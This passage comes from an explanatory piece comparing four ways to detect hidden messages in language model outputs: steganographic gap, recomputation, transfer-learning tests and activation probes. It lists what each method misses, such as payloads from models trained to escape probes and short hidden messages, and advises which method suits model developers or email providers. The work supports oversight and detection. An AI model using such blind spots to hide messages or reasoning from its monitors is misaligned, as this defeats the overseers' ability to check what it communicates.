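| Steganographic gap | A receiver that can decode, a comparable sentinel, tasks with known answers | Running both readers on many texts | Messages unrelated to the task, or that the receiver uses later |
| Recomputation | The model, its inputs and seeds, a trustworthy log | Rerunning a share of all responses | Messages the model itself chooses to write, and small ones within rounding differences |
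| Transfer-learning test | Permission to train the model | Training runs for each model | Messages that need no hidden reasoning |
| Activation probes | The model's internal values | Fitting the probes and designing test inputs | Payloads in models trained to escape the probes |

A company with its own model would do well to start with recomputation. It is the only one of the four methods that checks individual responses against an exact expectation, and it works against coding programs that no text classifier can detect. If a response passes, any large message in it probably came from the model, provided the log and the seeds are sound. The company can then use the gap or probes to investigate the model. If the model is writing to itself, the company has the advantage of controlling the receiver too.

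The transfer-learning test is better suited to deciding whether to rely on a model's written reasoning at all. A positive result wouldn't show that the model has ever hidden anything, and a model that tests negative might still hide short messages, which the models in Schulz and colleagues' experiments easily learned to do.

An email provider or a censor usually has only the messages. Neither can rerun the sender's model or test the recipient, so they have to rely on the text and on what they can see people do after reading it.
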